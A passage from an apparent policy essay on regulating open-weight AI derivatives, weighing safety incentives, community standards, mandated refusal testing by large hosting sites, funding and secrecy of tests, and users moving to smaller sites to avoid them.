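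Hedlin's plan would reward safety without making anyone's model illegal. However, it depends on safeguards that are hard to remove, and researchers have had only partial success in developing them. A criminal could also choose a more dangerous Chinese model over a safer American one. A ban has the same weakness, so the choice between Hedlin's plan and a ban depends partly on whether other countries would copy it.

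Other people want the law to set broad duties and leave the detail to shared standards. Seger and colleagues recommended that open-source communities help write standards for releasing models, and Partnership on AI hoped that its guidance would shape the EU's Code. Standards can change faster than laws, and people who understand the technology can help write them. Critics reply that large companies can afford to attend every meeting, so they may end up controlling community standards that have legal force. The complaints about the Code and the Open Source AI Definition suggest that this worry is reasonable, though nobody has shown that companies dictated either text.

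### Dividing the work

Suppose a government wanted derivative models to keep refusing requests for malware, as the original models did. Parliament could require large hosting sites to test their most popular derivatives and restrict those that fail. Security researchers, developers and victims' groups would write and update the test, because parliament would lack the expertise to decide which requests to include. A regulator would check a sample of the results and fine sites that did not comply.

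Each side would supply something the other lacks. The fines would give hosts a reason to look for problems before journalists find them, and a public test would give uploaders a clearer rule than they get from Hugging Face's unexplained removals. Law can also protect researchers, who have had good reason to fear that testing whether a system can produce sexual images of children was a crime. The EU's ban allows such tests if national law gives the tester a suitable defence, and the explanatory text mentions red-teaming as an example.

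The arrangement can fail if the community's part arrives late. The EU passed its high-risk rules before the standards were ready, and the missing standards helped to delay the rules. A law could avoid this by including a simple default test that applies until the community's standard is ready. Developers who disliked the default would then have a reason to finish the standard, whereas postponing the rules rewards developers for working slowly.

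It can also fail for lack of money. Volunteers who maintain a legally required test could end up as overstretched as OpenSSL's developers were. If AI companies paid them, people would doubt the test's independence. Funding them through a fee that the regulator collects from large hosts and developers would threaten that independence less, although the regulator could then pressure the testers.

A fixed test would also become easier to pass over time. MLCommons keeps its official questions secret for this reason, but secrecy makes it harder for uploaders to challenge a test that wrongly fails their model. The regulator could let an independent panel review disputed results without publishing the questions.

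If large hosts had to run the tests, some people who wanted models without refusals would use smaller sites or share files directly, as members of r/LocalLLaMA predicted. The rule would still protect casual users and slow the spread of the most dangerous derivatives. It would not stop a skilled attacker who already had the weights, so the decision whether to release them would matter as much as before.
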